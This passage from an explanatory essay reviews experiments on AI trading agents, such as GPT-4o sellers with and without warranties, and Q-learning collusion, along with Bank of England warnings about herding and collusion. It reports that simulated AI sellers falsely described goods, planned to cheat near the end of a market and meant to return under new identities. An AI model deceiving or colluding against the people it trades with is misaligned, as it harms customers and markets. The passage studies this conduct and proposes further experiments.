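The models may also behave differently with real money. Their instructions were to imagine that they were participants in an experiment, so Goldstein's point that algorithms cannot tell a laboratory from a market does not apply. A bank would also give its trading agent much more detailed instructions, but many of them would amount to making money, the goal that produced the worst conduct in the experiment. Sellers with the goal of maximising joint earnings were mostly honest but lost money on average, so few owners would choose that goal.

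### Reputation with an enforceable warranty

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether enforcement adds anything to reputation. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played both buyers and sellers in a simulated online shop. Sellers chose each product's true and advertised quality, while the platform fixed the prices. Buyers discovered the true quality after paying and left public ratings, which appeared after a delay.

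A seller earned $4 by selling a good product honestly and $6 by passing off a poor one as good. The deceived buyer lost $4. In half of the markets, sellers could also offer a warranty by depositing $8 for each item advertised as good. A buyer could challenge the description for $1 and would receive the deposit if the description was false, leaving the seller with a $2 loss. With these payoffs, a seller earns less on average by cheating on an item with a warranty than by selling honestly if buyers challenge more than one in four false descriptions.

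| Average over five runs | Ratings only | Ratings and warranties |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| Sales of falsely described products | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

False descriptions fell from about 13% of sales to 3%, and both buyers and sellers earned more. The sellers gained business by letting customers punish them, as rulers did when they welcomed merchant guilds.

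When the researchers asked sellers in the ratings-only market about their plans, all of them said they planned to cheat near the end, and about 63% said they planned to return under a new identity after damaging their old one. Human sellers do something similar. Lei and colleagues cite a study of eBay in which negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left the site.

The size of the effect is uncertain because small changes in the set-up changed the results substantially. In another test, the researchers let sellers exchange messages and put them under financial pressure, which should have encouraged cheating. But false sales in the ratings-only markets fell from 46 to between 7 and 10. When the pressure came from a price war, warranties made almost no difference, with 8 false sales with warranties and 10 without.

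Like other deposits, the warranty helps only against cheating that a victim can prove. But the seller makes a deposit on each item, so the total grows with its sales. The warranty should therefore deter a large seller as well as a small one, provided the platform is willing to enforce it against its best customer.

### How the tested agents compare with current models

Q-learning programs are much simpler than the leading AI systems of late 2026. The speculators in Dou and colleagues' market had a table of numbers and a memory of one period. Tsaknaki and colleagues used two small neural networks. Neither kind of program can read a rulebook or a warning letter from an exchange, and a Q-learner learns of a threat mainly by being punished.

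A current language model can understand a threat before anyone carries it out. It could read about what happened to Salomon Brothers and conclude that cheating customers is a bad idea. It could also work out which customers cannot leave, or which kinds of trade a regulator seldom checks. A more intelligent trader is better at responding to the terms of the inequality, but those terms still have to favour honesty for it to deal honestly.

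Collusion through punishment might become easier for more capable systems, since moving from simple Q-learning to planning was enough to produce joint manipulation. But more capable customers might be better at detecting and punishing collusion. None of these experiments tested the most capable models on both sides.

Simple learners still matter because firms may prefer them for fast trading, where a large language model would be slow and expensive. Dou and colleagues note that Nasdaq already has regulatory approval for an order type that uses reinforcement learning, the group of methods for learning from rewards that includes Q-learning.

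Newer models have also overtaken the ones in these studies, GPT-4o (released in 2024) and GPT-5.1 (released in November 2025). GPT-5.1's failure to punish cheats is therefore a poor guide to what a pension fund's agent would do today. But according to Erlei and Meub, the model correctly answered every question that checked its understanding, which shows that an AI buyer can understand the rules of a market and still be easy to exploit.

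### The Bank of England's warnings

The Bank of England's public position has changed quickly. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Hall said that if the Bank became concerned, it would usually speak to the firms first and then to regulators.

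By April 2026 the Bank of England was running simulations. It rejected a parliamentary committee's criticism that it was waiting to see what happened, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The simulations were to focus on herding, in which many agents make the same trade at once.

In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a conference of central bankers that they had to ensure the next technology surprise "does not become a test of financial stability" (*Agents of change*, 2026). She warned that trading agents could make prices more volatile by reacting in unison (Constantin, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026).

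In November 2026, Hall warned of collusion among agents as well as herding. Jakubowski reported that Hall also saw a threat to the supply of liquidity, the willingness of traders to keep buying and selling. The committee's assessment that month also covered agents that interact across institutions, according to Business Quarter.

Herding and collusion need different remedies. Agents that herd may each be following a sensible rule, and none has cheated anybody. The threat of losing customers does little to stop them, because each agent's conduct looks normal and the damage comes from their combined actions. A regulator could reduce herding by keeping firms from all using similar models.

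To collude, agents must detect and respond to each other's moves. In Dou and colleagues' simulations, moderate noise was enough to break up collusion, so a regulator might consider making individual trades harder to infer from prices. But this could also make it harder for victims to notice manipulation. Better records that only an exchange or regulator can see would avoid this problem by helping supervisors without helping the colluding agents.

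The experiments give some support to Hall's warning about collusion, but they used simulated markets and do not show that AI traders are colluding in real ones.

### The experiment nobody has run

None of these six studies varied a trader's size relative to its counterparties. Dou and colleagues varied the number of speculators, which changes how concentrated the market is, but did not make one speculator much larger than the rest. Tsaknaki and colleagues' algorithm could move the price, but it had no counterparties who could respond. Foscari and colleagues gave their two simulated traders random starting holdings but did not compare large holders with small ones.

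In Erlei and Meub's markets, one seller often ended up with most of the buyers. Each active seller had about three buyers, twice as many as in the experiment with people. These sellers were dominant in volume, and many cheated. But they had grown by attracting customers who could all have left in the next round, so they lacked the kind of dominance that matters most for restraint, the ability to do without others.

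Researchers could test that sense of dominance with a small change to the same market. Suppose three of the sellers could treat only one buyer each, while the fourth could treat all four buyers. If the large seller cheated and every buyer tried to leave, the small sellers could treat only three of them, and the fourth buyer would have to return to the large seller or go untreated. The researchers could then raise the small sellers' capacity step by step and see whether the large one became more honest.

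In the models by Compte and colleagues and by Carlin and colleagues, a trader's behavior depends on how much it would lose if others stopped cooperating. Nobody has checked whether AI traders respond to that loss or only to their share of the market. A trading experiment could test this by varying volume, power over prices and dependence on others separately.

The experiment would also need traders who don't know which round is the last, buyers who can share what they know, and current models on both sides. Project Logos, a joint Bank of England project that uses simulated AI portfolio managers, could provide a suitable market.
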